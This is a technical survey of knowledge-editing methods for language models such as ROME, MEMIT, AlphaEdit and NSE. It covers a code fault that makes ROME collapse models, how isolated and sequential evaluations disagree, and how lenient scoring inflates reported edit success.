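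A model can also be badly damaged while its perplexity is well below the threshold of 1,000. After 107 ordinary MEMIT edits, Llama-2-7B's perplexity was only 99.8, but its score on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, had fallen from 18.6% to 1.2%. Higher perplexity did go with worse task performance across 23 edited versions of each model, and the threshold reliably catches ruined models.

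A stable perplexity can also mean that the edits failed. With MEMIT on GPT-2 XL, perplexity after the hard sequence was only 72.92, but just 23 of the 107 edits had worked.

### The fault in ROME's released code

Nearly all the hard edits for GPT-2 XL and GPT-J had a subject that was a single common word at the start of the prompt, as in "Canada is a part of the". To check this pattern, Yang and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write new edits of the same form. Of 1,392 such edits, 469 (about 34%) broke GPT-2 XL under ROME, roughly a hundred times the rate in CounterFact. They found no collapses on zsRE, which fits the pattern because its prompts are questions, which rarely begin with their subject.

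Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Rebuilding ROME*, traced the collapses to a mismatch between ROME's formula and its released code. The formula uses one key, κ, which is an average over random lead-ins. The code replaced it in two places with κ₀, the key for the prompt without a lead-in:

Δ = (v − Wκ₀)(C⁻¹κ)ᵀ / (κᵀC⁻¹κ₀)

The two keys are usually similar, so the substitution does little harm. But if they point in very different directions, the denominator can come close to zero, which makes the update huge.

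A matrix with two weights shows why the edit still appears to work. Let C be the identity matrix, W = (0, 0) and the target 1, with κ = (1, 0) and κ₀ = (0.01, 1). The correct formula divides by 1 and gives W = (1, 0), while the released code divides by 0.01 and gives W = (100, 0). For κ₀, the matrix from the released code returns the target, 100 × 0.01 = 1, so the edit passes its efficacy test. But the output for an unrelated key such as (0.6, 0.8) rises from 0 to 60.

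Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing*, independently found the same fault. On GPT-2 XL, the denominator averaged 0.04 for edits that broke the model and 9.60 for normal ones, while the numerators differed only by a factor of about two. They also explained why the position of the subject matters. The first token of a text has no preceding context, and in these models its key differs greatly from the keys of later tokens. For "Canada is a part of the", κ₀ is a first-token key, whereas κ comes mostly from texts in which other words precede "Canada". When the researchers put random text in front of the prompts, the unusual keys disappeared.

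Llama-2-7B normally avoids this problem because its tokenizer adds a special token at the start of every text. Without that token, it collapses on such edits too. The 21 edits that disabled Llama-2-7B even with the token had subjects ending in a period, such as "Joe Garagiola Sr.", and Yang and colleagues did not explain these failures. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) reports that periods can produce the same kind of extreme internal activations as first tokens, which may explain them. This is a guess, since that paper doesn't study editing, and it doesn't account for why the same 21 edits did not harm Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B.

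More recently, Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026), in *KnowledgeDebugger*, tried the pattern on three new edits to GPT-2 XL:

- Moving China to Antarctica, with "China" at the start of the prompt, multiplied perplexity by about 50.
- An edit about Sri Lanka, which also starts its prompt but takes more than one token, left perplexity almost unchanged.
- An edit about Germany, a single token in the middle of its prompt, did no harm either.

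The China edit no longer caused a collapse with the repaired version of ROME in EasyEdit. Three edits are too few to establish how common the problem is, but each harmless edit lacks just one of the two features, which suggests that a collapse needs both.

### The same 5,000 edits, isolated and in sequence

Gupta and colleagues repaired the code in two ways. One version uses the averaged key throughout, as Meng and colleagues intended, and the other uses the bare-prompt key throughout. They tested both on GPT-J with 5,000 CounterFact edits, first in isolation and then in sequence. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the other three:

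| Test | Version of ROME | Efficacy | Generalization | Locality | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated | Released code | 99.92 | 96.29 | 75.80 | 89.32 |
| Isolated | Averaged key | 99.74 | 99.09 | 80.62 | 92.22 |
| Isolated | Bare-prompt key | 99.90 | 97.04 | 80.00 | 91.42 |
| Sequential | Released code | 62.43 | 59.12 | 52.05 | 57.53 |
| Sequential | Averaged key | 97.92 | 96.23 | 59.52 | 80.20 |
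| Sequential | Bare-prompt key | 99.94 | 94.05 | 52.57 | 75.64 |

The averaged-key repair scores less than three points higher than the released code when edits are tested in isolation, but nearly 23 points higher when they are made in sequence. On GPT-2 XL, the faulty released code even scored slightly higher in isolation, 89.35 to 89.18, so someone choosing between the two versions by that average would have picked the one that can destroy the model.

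The isolated edits contained evidence of the fault. Before they knew the cause, Gupta and colleagues plotted the size of the weight change for each isolated edit and the variety of words in the text the model wrote afterwards. Some edits formed a separate cluster with very large weight changes. In sequential runs, the model collapsed at one of these edits.

Isolated testing can therefore find edits that disable the model, but only if it measures the model's general ability and looks at the worst results as well as the average. The size of the weight change is the easiest warning sign to check, because a script can compute it for every edit without querying the model.

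The repair prevents collapse, but most of the difficult edits still fail. When Yang and colleagues used the averaged key throughout, the highest perplexity among GPT-2 XL's former collapse cases fell from 26,085 to 70.7, close to normal. But only 5.2% of those edits produced the new answer, compared with over 90% of normal edits, because the update was written for the averaged key while the test prompt still produced the unusual first-token key. Adding random text before the prompt raised efficacy to 100%, though few users would want to do that. The repair is still a clear gain, since an ordinary efficacy test detects a failed edit but not a ruined model.

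### Damage that remains without disabling edits

Even with the averaged key, locality on GPT-J was 80.62 when edits were made in isolation and 59.52 after 5,000 sequential edits. Such a drop can happen without any single edit disabling the model. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that general ability still declines over long sequences and that the weight changes keep growing.

Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024) had already separated the two kinds of damage in *WilKE* by removing the suspect edits. They made 1,024 ROME edits to GPT-2 XL and GPT-J and tracked the size of the edited layer's weights, which rose steadily between sudden jumps. The jumps occurred at the same facts when they changed the order of the edits, and also when they made those edits alone. Without those facts, the weights grew much less but still steadily, and the model still got worse. This corresponds to the third row of the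 diagnostic table, except that removing the harmful edits delayed the decline considerably.

Hu and colleagues thought the jumps happened because ROME edited the wrong layer for those facts, and they found other layers where the same edits did less damage. The inconsistent keys are probably the better explanation, because correcting them stops the collapse without changing the layer.

Batch editing is another way to check whether particular facts cause the damage in MEMIT and AlphaEdit. When Liu and colleagues tested their batch-equivalent method, MEMIT and AlphaEdit failed after about 2,000 sequential CounterFact edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, but batch editing with them still worked at 10,000 edits. If a few facts were harmful however the method inserted them, batch editing should have failed too.

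An early collapse is harder to interpret when the edits have not been tested individually on a fresh model. *On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks* (2026) reports that ROME's retention and locality on GPT-2 XL both fell to zero within 25 sequential edits, and that ROME also collapsed on GPT-J. MEMIT kept perfect scores on GPT-J, so the paper attributes the collapse to ROME rather than to weight editing in general. At the rate that Yang and colleagues found in CounterFact, only about 8% of random 25-edit sequences would contain an edit that disables GPT-2 XL. Applying each of the 25 edits to a fresh model would show whether this sequence contained such an edit.

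Earlier edits can also help later ones. In *More Edits, More Stable*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran the second half of a long sequence of edits on Llama-3-8B-Instruct twice, once after the first half and once from the base model. The methods they tested, which include UltraEdit and RLEdit, rescale each update using a running mean and spread, computed over all the edits so far. The second half worked better when it followed the first. Ma and colleagues attribute this to more accurate running statistics, which the model that started halfway had to build from scratch. The comparison resets the weights and the statistics together, so it can't show how much each contributed. Restoring only the weights and keeping the statistics would separate the two effects, although it would be a mistake in an ordinary isolated test.

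## How well isolated scores predict performance over a sequence

The method with the best isolated score may not be the best choice for a long series of edits. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang and colleagues tested the same methods on isolated edits and on edits made in sequence. On one of their three models, the two methods with the best isolated scores came last after 1,000 sequential edits.

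### QAEdit, tested both ways

QAEdit, the dataset built for these tests, contains 19,249 ordinary questions from three existing collections: Natural Questions (real Google searches), TriviaQA (trivia) and SimpleQA (short factual questions from OpenAI). One record pairs the question "To whom was Grete Stern married?" with the answer "Horacio Coppola". Methods such as ROME also need the subject of each question to be marked, so GPT-4 marked it. GPT-4 also reworded each question for the generalization test. The locality questions came from zsRE.

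The models were Llama-2-7b-chat, Mistral-7b and Llama-3-8b. The methods were MEMIT, MEND, GRACE, WISE, the repaired ROME with the averaged key, and FT-M, a form of fine-tuning that trains the model on every token of the new answer. MEND is missing from the main Llama-3-8b results because it didn't work with that model's design.

The table gives efficacy on Llama-3-8b under both the older scoring, which supplies the correct earlier words and counts matching tokens, and the realistic scoring, in which GPT-4o-mini judges the model's own answer:

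| Method | Isolated, older scoring | Isolated, realistic scoring | 1,000 in sequence, older scoring | 1,000 in sequence, realistic scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 0.987 | 0.691 | 0.034 | 0.001 |
| MEMIT | 0.967 | 0.649 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| FT-M | 1.000 | 0.560 | 0.925 | 0.229 |
| WISE | 0.910 | 0.121 | 0.526 | 0.072 |
| GRACE | 0.999 | 0.018 | 0.368 | 0.022 |

Under realistic scoring, ROME and MEMIT drop from the top of the table to the bottom, and FT-M rises from third place to first. The rank correlation between the two rankings is −0.5, where 1 means the same order and −1 means an exact reversal.

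The reversal at the top occurs on only some models. On Llama-2-7b-chat, FT-M scores highest both in isolation (0.611) and in sequence (0.531), but ROME and MEMIT drop from second and third in isolation to below WISE and GRACE in sequence. On Mistral-7b, four methods are almost tied in isolation, with scores from 0.544 to 0.563. After 1,000 edits, FT-M scores 0.454 and the other three score 0.002 or less. The rank correlations between isolated and sequential scores for these two models are 0.09 and −0.03, so the isolated ranking is almost no use for predicting the sequential one.

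Methods keep different shares of their isolated scores over a sequence of edits, and the share can also vary by model, so reducing every isolated score by a fixed proportion wouldn't predict sequential performance well. FT-M keeps 87% of its isolated score on Llama-2-7b-chat, 81% on Mistral-7b and 41% on Llama-3-8b, while ROME keeps about 0.2% on each.

Low isolated scores are more informative than high ones, which weren't enough to pick out a good method in these results. Every method that scored below 0.25 in isolation also scored below 0.20 in sequence, so an isolated test was enough to rule out a poor method.

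FT-M's edits also damaged unrelated knowledge, which makes its lead less useful than it looks. On Llama-3-8b, FT-M's locality under realistic scoring was 0.610 after a single edit, compared with 0.920 for ROME, and it fell to 0.004 after 1,000 edits. GRACE's locality stayed at 1.000, but almost none of its edits worked.

The isolated test covered all 10,467 QAEdit questions that Llama-3-8b had answered wrongly, while the sequential test used 1,000 that all three models had answered wrongly. Those 1,000 are probably harder, so small differences between the tests, such as GRACE's rise from 0.018 to 0.022, mean little. Harder questions are unlikely to explain the collapse, though, because ROME also fell from 0.820 to 0.020 and MEMIT from 0.803 to zero on zsRE, for which Yang and colleagues describe no such selection.

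### The same 100 facts, and UniEdit

He, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking and Rethinking Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models*, used the same 100 facts for both tests. They edited a version of Llama-8B that DeepSeek had trained to reason in writing before it answers. A second language model judged the answers. The table gives the percentage of edits that worked on zsRE and on a set of false facts about popular Wikipedia subjects:

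| Method | zsRE, isolated | zsRE, sequential | False facts, isolated | False facts, sequential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 43 | 46 | 31 | 33 |
| ROME | 36 | 1 | 30 | 0 |
| MEND | 36 | 0 | 32 | 0 |
| GRACE | 31 | 38 | 12 | 12 |
| WISE | 8 | 2 | 8 | 0 |

On the false facts, AlphaEdit, ROME and MEND score within two points of each other in isolation, a difference well within the noise for 100 facts. After the sequence, only AlphaEdit's edits still work. The isolated score predicts AlphaEdit's result well but does not predict that ROME and MEND fail.

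AlphaEdit's efficacy held up better than its locality, which fell from 13.5% to 8.0% on zsRE. The model's average score across five sets of competition and exam math problems barely changed, from 53.5% before editing to 53.1% after 100 AlphaEdit edits. With ROME, the average was 50.7% after ten edits and zero after 100.

Results for medical facts are similar. According to *Beyond Memorization* (2025), LoRA did well on single edits, but its accuracy fell to near zero after 50 to 100 sequential edits, the sharpest decline of any method tested. AlphaEdit was again the most stable.

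*UniEdit* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) made a broader comparison. Its dataset has about 311,000 records from Wikidata in 25 fields, from astronomy to art. Its generalization questions are harder than simple rewordings because the model has to combine the new fact with another one. For example, one edit places a nebula in the constellation Cepheus, and the model is then asked which constellation borders the one containing the nebula.

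The main results give the average of efficacy, generalization and locality. On GPT-J, ROME scored 80.24 and AlphaEdit 80.43, and on GPT-2 XL they scored 74.87 and 75.12. On these scores, a researcher would have little reason to prefer either method. In sequential runs, however, ROME declined more than any other method, while AlphaEdit declined much less.

The isolated scores did identify one good method. SERAC, which keeps its edits in a memory, had the best average isolated score on all three models and was among the most robust when edits were made in sequence. GRACE was just as robust, but because its edits had almost no effect beyond the exact prompt. Its generalization score on GPT-J was 33.16, against 33.04 for the unedited model. Chen and colleagues scored generalization leniently, mostly by checking whether each word of the answer was among the model's five most likely choices, so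 a realistic test would probably give lower scores.

### How answers are produced and judged

Published isolated scores can be too high because of how the model answers and how the answer is judged, independently of resets. When Yang and colleagues changed only these two things and kept the resets, average efficacy on QAEdit fell from 0.956 to 0.389.

One cause is teacher forcing, which means feeding the model the correct earlier words of the answer. In the Grete Stern example, suppose the edited model would begin its answer with the wrong first name. The test marks that token wrong, but then supplies "Horacio" and has the model predict the next token. The model may then produce "Coppola" and get partial credit for an answer it would not have given a user.

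Another cause is cutting the answer off at the length of the correct one. One question asks when April Fools' Day ends at noon, and the correct answer is "April 1st". An edited model wrote "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd". Only "April 1st" remains after the cut, so the edit passes.

To see how much each practice matters, Yang and colleagues tested 3,000 QAEdit questions on Llama-3-8b, again one edit at a time. Their results can be arranged so that each row adds one change to the row above:

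| Scoring | FT-M | ROME | MEMIT | WISE | GRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older scoring | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.965 | 0.908 | 0.998 |
| Put an instruction before the question | 0.937 | 0.930 | 0.907 | 0.838 | 0.412 |
| Stop teacher forcing | 0.800 | 0.851 | 0.786 | 0.592 | 0.036 |
| Have a language model judge the answer | 0.751 | 0.783 | 0.704 | 0.482 | 0.003 |
| Let the model finish its answer | 0.528 | 0.556 | 0.529 | 0.108 | 0.000 |

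For every method except GRACE, the last change has the largest effect. The edited models often gave the right answer and then kept writing, repeating it or adding something false. GRACE fails much earlier, when the instruction "Please answer the question" is added. The edit had been made without the instruction, and the extra words stopped GRACE from working on most questions. The size of each drop depends partly on the order of the changes. Without the instruction, letting FT-M's models finish their answers cut its score from 1.000 to 0.202.

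Lenient scoring can also hide or exaggerate the effect of a sequence. For FT-M on Llama-3-8b, the score falls only from 1.000 in isolation to 0.925 over a sequence of 1,000 edits under the older scoring, but it falls by more than half under realistic scoring. For GRACE, the older scoring gives a drop from 0.999 to 0.368, which suggests that the sequence caused most of the failures. Under realistic scoring, GRACE scores about 0.02 both in isolation and in sequence, so its edits hardly worked even in isolation.

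Even without a sequence of edits, the ranking of methods can depend on how they are scored. In *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors*, Pohl, Ploner and Akbik (2025) compared MEMIT, LoRA and two methods that put new facts into the prompt, inserting 16 CounterFact facts at a time into GPT-J. MEMIT ranked first, with 0.866, when the new answer only had to be more probable than the old one, but last, with 0.312, when each token had to be the model's top choice. They also found that the ranking could change with the number of facts per batch.

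### Between one edit at a time and one large batch

Yang and colleagues also applied the edits in a sequence of batches, trying sizes of up to 80 facts for FT-M and 1,000 for MEMIT. No combination of method and batch size reached 30% efficacy after 1,000 edits to Llama-3-8b. MEMIT did best with all the edits in one batch and got much worse as the batches shrank, while larger batches made FT-M much worse, and it did best with one edit at a time.

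Yang and colleagues suggest that this comes from how each method handles a batch. FT-M minimizes the total error over the whole batch, which can leave some facts poorly learned. MEMIT computes a separate value for each fact, then solves for one update that fits them all. A comparison at a single batch size would therefore favor one of the two methods.

The one-batch result also helps explain the gap between isolated and sequential scores. When MEMIT inserted all the facts in a single batch, so that no edit followed another, fewer than 30% of them held, compared with 64.9% in isolation. The harder questions may account for some of this difference. The rest comes from putting so many facts into one model, whatever their order.

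In a smaller experiment, MEMIT inserted 100 facts in five batches of 20, and every earlier batch was retested after each new one. The first batch scored well initially, but its score dropped sharply as later batches were added. The later batches also scored lower when first tested. A low final score for MEMIT therefore reflects both edits that were lost and edits that failed when first made.

MEND scored zero at every batch size. Those runs used Llama-3-8b, which was left out of the main MEND results as incompatible, so they may show only that MEND doesn't run properly on that model. But MEND also scored zero after 1,000 single edits to each of the other two models. Yang and colleagues attribute this to MEND's helper networks, which were trained to edit the original model and can't adapt to one that has changed.

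### Why repaired ROME survived in *Rebuilding ROME*

The collapse of repaired ROME here seems to contradict Gupta and colleagues, who found that its efficacy was still 97.92% after 5,000 sequential edits, a run five times as long as this one.

The scoring explains part of the difference. Gupta and colleagues only compared the probabilities of the new and old answers, while Yang and colleagues used a much stricter test. In Yang and colleagues' results, after 1,000 CounterFact edits to Llama-3-8b, ROME scored 0.484 under the older scoring and 0.022 under the realistic scoring.

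The score also depends on which facts are edited. With the same model and number of edits, ROME scored 0.484 on CounterFact, 0.087 on zsRE and 0.034 on QAEdit under the older scoring. Gupta and colleagues used CounterFact, which gave the highest of these scores. The new answers in CounterFact are often a single word, such as "Glasgow", while a longer answer like "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" gives the model more chances to make a mistake.

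But the models must also have ended up in very different states. In the 5,000-edit run on GPT-J, the new answer's probability exceeded the old one's by 72 percentage points on average, so most edits had a strong effect and didn't pass only because the test was lenient. GPT-J also kept much of its ability on language tasks. Llama-3-8b, by contrast, scored zero on locality under realistic scoring after only 1,000 CounterFact edits.

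However, GPT-J was still damaged. On neighborhood prompts, which are about similar subjects, the true answer's average lead in probability over the false one had fallen to only 0.16 percentage points.

Gupta and colleagues tested GPT-J and GPT-2 XL, while Yang and colleagues tested two Llama models and Mistral-7b. Because the papers have no model in common, comparing them can't show how much of the remaining gap comes from the model and how much from the scoring. Repeating the GPT-J run with the model generating its own answers would help settle this.

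### The dispute over realism

Critics of isolated testing argue that it measures the wrong thing, because facts keep changing and a deployed model would need many updates. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) says that realistic tests should use continuous updates instead of single edits. The number of updates could be very large. *WikiBigEdit*, a benchmark built from real changes to Wikidata, has more than 500,000 question–answer pairs.

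The QAEdit results support the critics on this point. Realistic efficacy after 1,000 edits was 9.3%, averaged over the methods on each model and then over the three models. Without FT-M, the average is below 3%. Anyone who chose ROME for Llama-3-8b because of its isolated score would have ended up with an unusable model.

Making edits in sequence doesn't by itself make a test realistic, though. Anand ran five combinations of model and method with their published settings. After 1,000 sequential edits, three of the five models had fallen to chance on MMLU. Edit success stayed at 1.00 and locality looked normal, so a sequential test that measured only these usual scores would have missed the decline.

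A model can also score well after sequential editing and still do poorly in ordinary use. Yao, Chen and colleagues note in a progress report that Llama-3-8B reached 91.13% on reworded prompts after sequential editing with AlphaEdit, but the text it wrote was still unsatisfactory. A model might name a company's new chief executive when asked directly, then go back to the old one in a story. When He and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct write full answers after a long AlphaEdit sequence on zsRE, 55.5% of its answers to reworded questions were correct. The two figures come from different tests, but they suggest that the scoring method matters as much for sequential edits as for isolated ones.

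Defenders of isolated testing reply that it shows what one edit does, without the effects of earlier ones. GRACE, for example, has a realistic score of 0.022 after 1,000 edits, but its isolated score is also low, at 0.018, so accumulated damage doesn't explain the failure. A researcher who had run only the sequence might have tried to fix interference between edits, when the problem was that the edits didn't work outside their exact prompt.

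Some experiments need only one edit. Gupta and colleagues mention that researchers use ROME in interpretability, which studies how models work internally, and in unlearning, which tries to remove information from a model. If someone changes one fact to see how a model recalls it and then discards the edited copy, ROME's score of 0.001 after 1,000 edits doesn't matter. The relevant figures for Llama-3-8b are the isolated efficacy of 0.691 and locality of 0.920. The researcher should still check that each edit worked, because about three in ten fail when the model has to produce the answer on its own. The older scoring gives 0.987, which would suggest that almost all edits work.

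Ren and colleagues raise a further objection, that even one edit may distort a model in ways the usual scores don't detect. They split a layer's output into perpendicular directions and compare the change an edit makes along each direction with the output's usual size there:

R = change caused by the edit / usual size in that direction

Suppose an edit shifts the output by 0.01 in each of two directions, and the output's usual sizes in those directions are 10 and 0.001. R, the shift divided by the usual size, is then 0.001 in the first direction and 10 in the second. The shift is negligible in the first direction but ten times the usual size in the second. In one layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the strongest direction was about 57 million times as strong as the weakest. A single edit often pushed R above 1 in many directions.

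This shows that a small edit can be large relative to a weak direction, but it doesn't show that weak directions matter, and Ren and colleagues say they don't assume they do. ROME's high locality after one edit suggests that the distortion usually does little harm to unrelated answers at first. It could still matter after hundreds of edits, when locality has also collapsed.

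## Sequential methods that keep the original model as a reference

Resetting a model undoes the damage from an edit but also removes the new fact, so nobody can reset a model in daily use after every correction. Several methods for long sequences of edits get part of the benefit of resetting by keeping something from the original model, such as its weights or a record of the input directions its knowledge uses, and referring back to it at each edit.

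### AlphaEdit's protected directions

MEMIT balances two errors, one on the new facts and one on existing knowledge. *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) argues that this balance favors the new facts too much. Its method allows only weight updates that leave the layer's output for existing keys unchanged.

To find such changes, they put the keys of 100,000 Wikipedia facts into a matrix K₀ and looked for input directions that these keys hardly use. A projection matrix P removes everything else from an update Δ, so that

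(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀

In the earlier example of a matrix with two weights, suppose existing knowledge uses only the key (1, 0), for which W = (1, 0) returns 1. A new fact has the key (0.6, 0.8) and the target −1. P lets only the second weight change, and it must become −2, because 0.6 + 0.8 × (−2) = −1. The resulting W = (1, −2) still returns 1 for the old key, and it is the joint solution that ROME did not reach when it made the two edits in sequence.

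This protection can also make an edit fail. If the new fact's key were (1, 0), no permitted change could alter its output. In a real model almost no direction is completely unused, so Fang and colleagues treat a direction as free if its eigenvalue, which measures its use, is at most 0.01. The equation therefore holds only approximately, and only for the keys in the sample.

AlphaEdit still leaves some of the model's original behavior unprotected. After 2,000 CounterFact edits to Llama-3-8B in batches of 100, its locality score fell from 89.5% to 67.9%, while MEMIT's fell to 51.6%.

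The projection also doesn't cover earlier edits, because their keys aren't in K₀. AlphaEdit handles those with its running sum over past keys, which penalizes changes to their outputs without forbidding them. This memory seems essential, since Liu and colleagues found in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* that versions of AlphaEdit, MEMIT and a relative of ROME typically deteriorated within a few hundred edits without it but lasted for thousands with it. Fang and colleagues found that the projection helps too, raising editing scores by 28% on average when added to MEMIT and two other methods.

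Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit*, confirmed the main scores at 2,000 edits and then continued to 10,000:

| Model | Efficacy after 2,000 edits | After 5,000 | After 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 99.25 | 49.02 | 69.35 |
| GPT2-XL | 99.50 | 49.22 | 48.48 |
| GPT-J | 99.80 | 48.28 | 97.83 |

A score near 50% is chance level on this test. GPT-J's recovery is hard to believe, since further editing is unlikely to restore thousands of lost facts. The result at 5,000 edits may come from a faulty run, and Suresh and Hariharan leave open whether the recovery is real. Their tests of general ability, repeated every 1,000 edits, are more convincing. Llama-3-8B's MMLU score fell from about 0.6 to nearly 0.1 by 10,000 edits, while GPT-J and GPT2-XL never collapsed.

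They also found that the edited models wrote incoherent text even at 2,000 edits, when efficacy, generalization and locality all matched the original paper's results. Replacing a suspect text-generation function seemed to fix the unedited models but not the edited ones. A fault in the code could still be the cause, but if the editing caused the incoherence, the usual scores did not reflect the problem at all.

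### NSE: new values from the original weights

In a sequence of edits, a locate-then-edit method normally searches for each new value vector on a model that earlier edits have changed. This contributes to the feedback loop in which longer value vectors lead to larger weights, which in turn lead to longer value vectors.

Jiang, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Neuron-Level Sequential Editing for Large Language Models*, avoid this by using the original weights to search for each fact's target output. The 500th fact therefore gets the same target output as it would in an isolated test. Their method, NSE, needs only a saved copy of the matrices it edits. It uses the copy to find the target but applies the update to the current weights, whereas a reset would restore the original ones.

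NSE has three further parts:

- It adds the keys of each round of edits to the set that later updates should preserve.
- It changes only the part of the matrix that belongs to the most active neurons, choosing the smallest group that accounts for a set share of the total activation.
- It repeats the edit for any fact whose output is still too far from the target.

The NSE and AlphaEdit papers report the same scores for the unedited Llama-3-8B and use the same number of CounterFact edits and the same batch size, so their results can go side by side:

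| Method | Efficacy | Generalization | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edits | 7.85 | 10.58 | 89.48 |
| MEMIT | 65.65 | 64.65 | 51.56 |
| AlphaEdit | 98.90 | 94.22 | 67.88 |
| NSE | 96.14 | 78.42 | 87.66 |

NSE lost less than two points of locality, but its edits carried over to rewordings less often than AlphaEdit's. On zsRE, its efficacy was 62.3%, against 94.5% for AlphaEdit. Changing fewer neurons may protect neighboring facts but weaken the edits, though the table alone can't show which part of NSE is responsible for these results.

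### Matching one joint edit at every step

Liu and colleagues use the original model more fully. Their algorithm makes edits one at a time, but after each edit the weights equal those that a single batch edit of all the facts so far would have produced. For one layer, it works as follows:

1. Save the original matrix W₀. Set A₀ to a multiple of C, the matrix that describes keys in ordinary text, and set the total change Δ₀ to zero.
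2. For the j-th fact, use the original model to compute the key κⱼ and the residual rⱼ = vⱼ − W₀κⱼ.
3. Add the key to the running matrix: Aⱼ = Aⱼ₋₁ + κⱼκⱼᵀ.
4. Correct the total change: Δⱼ = Δⱼ₋₁ + (rⱼ − Δⱼ₋₁κⱼ)κⱼᵀAⱼ⁻¹.
5. Set the weights to Wⱼ = W₀ + Δⱼ.

In the fourth step, Δⱼ₋₁κⱼ is what earlier edits have added to the output for this key. Subtracting it from the residual leaves what the new edit still has to add.

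The formula in the fourth step follows from the joint edit of the first j facts, Δⱼ = BⱼAⱼ⁻¹, where Bⱼ is the sum of rᵢκᵢᵀ over those facts. Adding the jth fact gives Bⱼ = Δⱼ₋₁Aⱼ₋₁ + rⱼκⱼᵀ. Replacing Aⱼ₋₁ with Aⱼ − κⱼκⱼᵀ and multiplying on the right by Aⱼ⁻¹ gives the formula.

The earlier pair of edits shows the difference from ROME. The keys are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), with targets 1 and −1, and W₀ = (0, 0). Let A₀ be 0.01 times the identity matrix, which only weakly protects the original knowledge. The first edit changes W to (0.99, 0), and the second changes it to about (0.98, −1.95). The outputs are then 0.98 and −0.98, both close to their targets, whereas with ROME the first output fell to 0.04. The second edit barely changes the first weight here because A already contains the first key.

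On a real computer, the result depends on how the program carries out these steps. Liu and colleagues compared three versions with a true batch edit of Qwen3-8B on CounterFact:

| How the program computes the weights | Success after 2,000 edits | After 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| One batch edit | 97.6 | 91.3 |
| From the saved W₀ each time | 97.6 | 91.3 |
| From the previous weights, with a newly computed A⁻¹ | 96.9 | 88.2 |
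| From the previous weights, with A⁻¹ updated step by step | 95.3 | 81.2 |

Rounding errors build up when each step starts from the weights left by the last one, just as they do when a script resets a model by subtracting an update. Starting each step from the saved weights avoids this, in effect by resetting the layer after every edit and then inserting all the facts again in one joint update.

The step-by-step version takes nine hours to make 10,000 edits to Llama-3-8B, compared with 16 for MEMIT and 18 for AlphaEdit. The most accurate version has to compute a new inverse whenever the weights change. It could save time by adding facts to the sums as they arrive and computing the weights only when someone needs the model.

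### What the Qwen3-8B results show

The most accurate version held up well over 10,000 CounterFact edits to Qwen3-8B:

| Edits | Success | Generalization | Locality | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 98.8 | 54.4 | 11.3 | 72.5 |
| 5,000 | 95.7 | 51.6 | 9.9 | 72.5 |
| 10,000 | 91.3 | 49.0 | 8.8 | 70.5 |

The fall in MMLU may be noise. All the general-ability scores are multiples of 0.5, as they would be if each test had 200 questions. In that case, a two-point fall would be a difference of four questions.

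The locality score is low, at 11.3%, partly because the test is strict. The expected answer has to be the model's top choice, and even an unedited model often fails to give it. Liu and colleagues don't report an unedited score for Qwen3-8B. On Llama-3-8B, GRACE and SERAC, which leave the weights unchanged, scored 21.6%, so the unedited model would probably score about the same. AlphaEdit's batch-equivalent version scored 20.8% on Llama-3-8B after 10,000 edits, a small loss by comparison. For Qwen3-8B, the damage from the first 1,000 edits is unknown, but the next 9,000 lowered the locality score by more than a fifth.

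The guarantee of matching a batch edit is also limited when a method edits several layers. In these experiments, each of the five edited layers had an independent target. With MEMIT's usual procedure, edits to lower layers change the keys and residuals above them, so the sums stored for the higher layers become outdated.

Liu and colleagues tested two ways of finding values in this setting, again with 10,000 edits to Qwen3-8B. On CounterFact, values from the original model gave 89.7% success and values from the current, edited model gave 93.8%, compared with 92.1% for an ordinary MEMIT batch. On zsRE, the current model's values gave 98.3%, compared with 91.3% for the batch.

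This seems to contradict NSE, where values computed from the edited model caused serious damage. The search probably works here because the batch-equivalent update keeps damage to the model low enough. Using the original model may matter most for methods that would otherwise quickly damage the model being edited.

Editing the same fact twice would cause another difficulty. If one edit moves Gazi University to Glasgow and a later one moves it to Rome, the sums contain both requests for nearly the same key, and a joint solution returns something between the two values. A program that stored the first edit's key and residual could subtract their contribution from the sums before adding the second edit.

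### Lifelong normalization

UltraEdit and RLEdit instead keep running statistics about the edits. Ma and colleagues call this lifelong normalization. For each fact, the method takes the vector that enters the edited layer and the gradient at the layer's output, which shows how that output should move. It subtracts a running mean from each number in these vectors and divides the result by a running standard deviation. It then solves for a weight change, penalizing large ones.

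Subtracting the mean gradient removes what the edits have in common. Suppose two unrelated facts have gradients (10, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 1), and the mean over many edits is (10, 0, 0). The two gradients point in almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.99, so their updates would reinforce each other. After the subtraction, the gradients are (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), which are orthogonal. Dividing by the standard deviation keeps the updates at a usable size.

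Ma and colleagues prove that updates for unrelated facts become nearly orthogonal on average and that the expected size of each update stays bounded. The proof assumes that the distribution of gradients changes more and more slowly over the sequence. Small updates help slow this change, which makes the running statistics more accurate and keeps the next updates small. Ma and colleagues use this to explain why early edits can help later ones. A bound on each update doesn't bound the total, because even perfectly orthogonal updates of equal length add up to a change that grows with the square root of their number.

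Their own method, StableEdit, adds a warm-up with a few edits to establish the statistics. It also corrects for correlations between the numbers in a gradient. They tested each part on Mistral-7B, with about 20,000 edits from WikiBigEdit:

| Version | Efficacy | Generalization | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edits | 39.14 | 38.21 | 41.62 |
| StableEdit | 78.90 | 72.57 | 47.36 |
| Without the warm-up | 76.96 | 71.13 | 46.84 |
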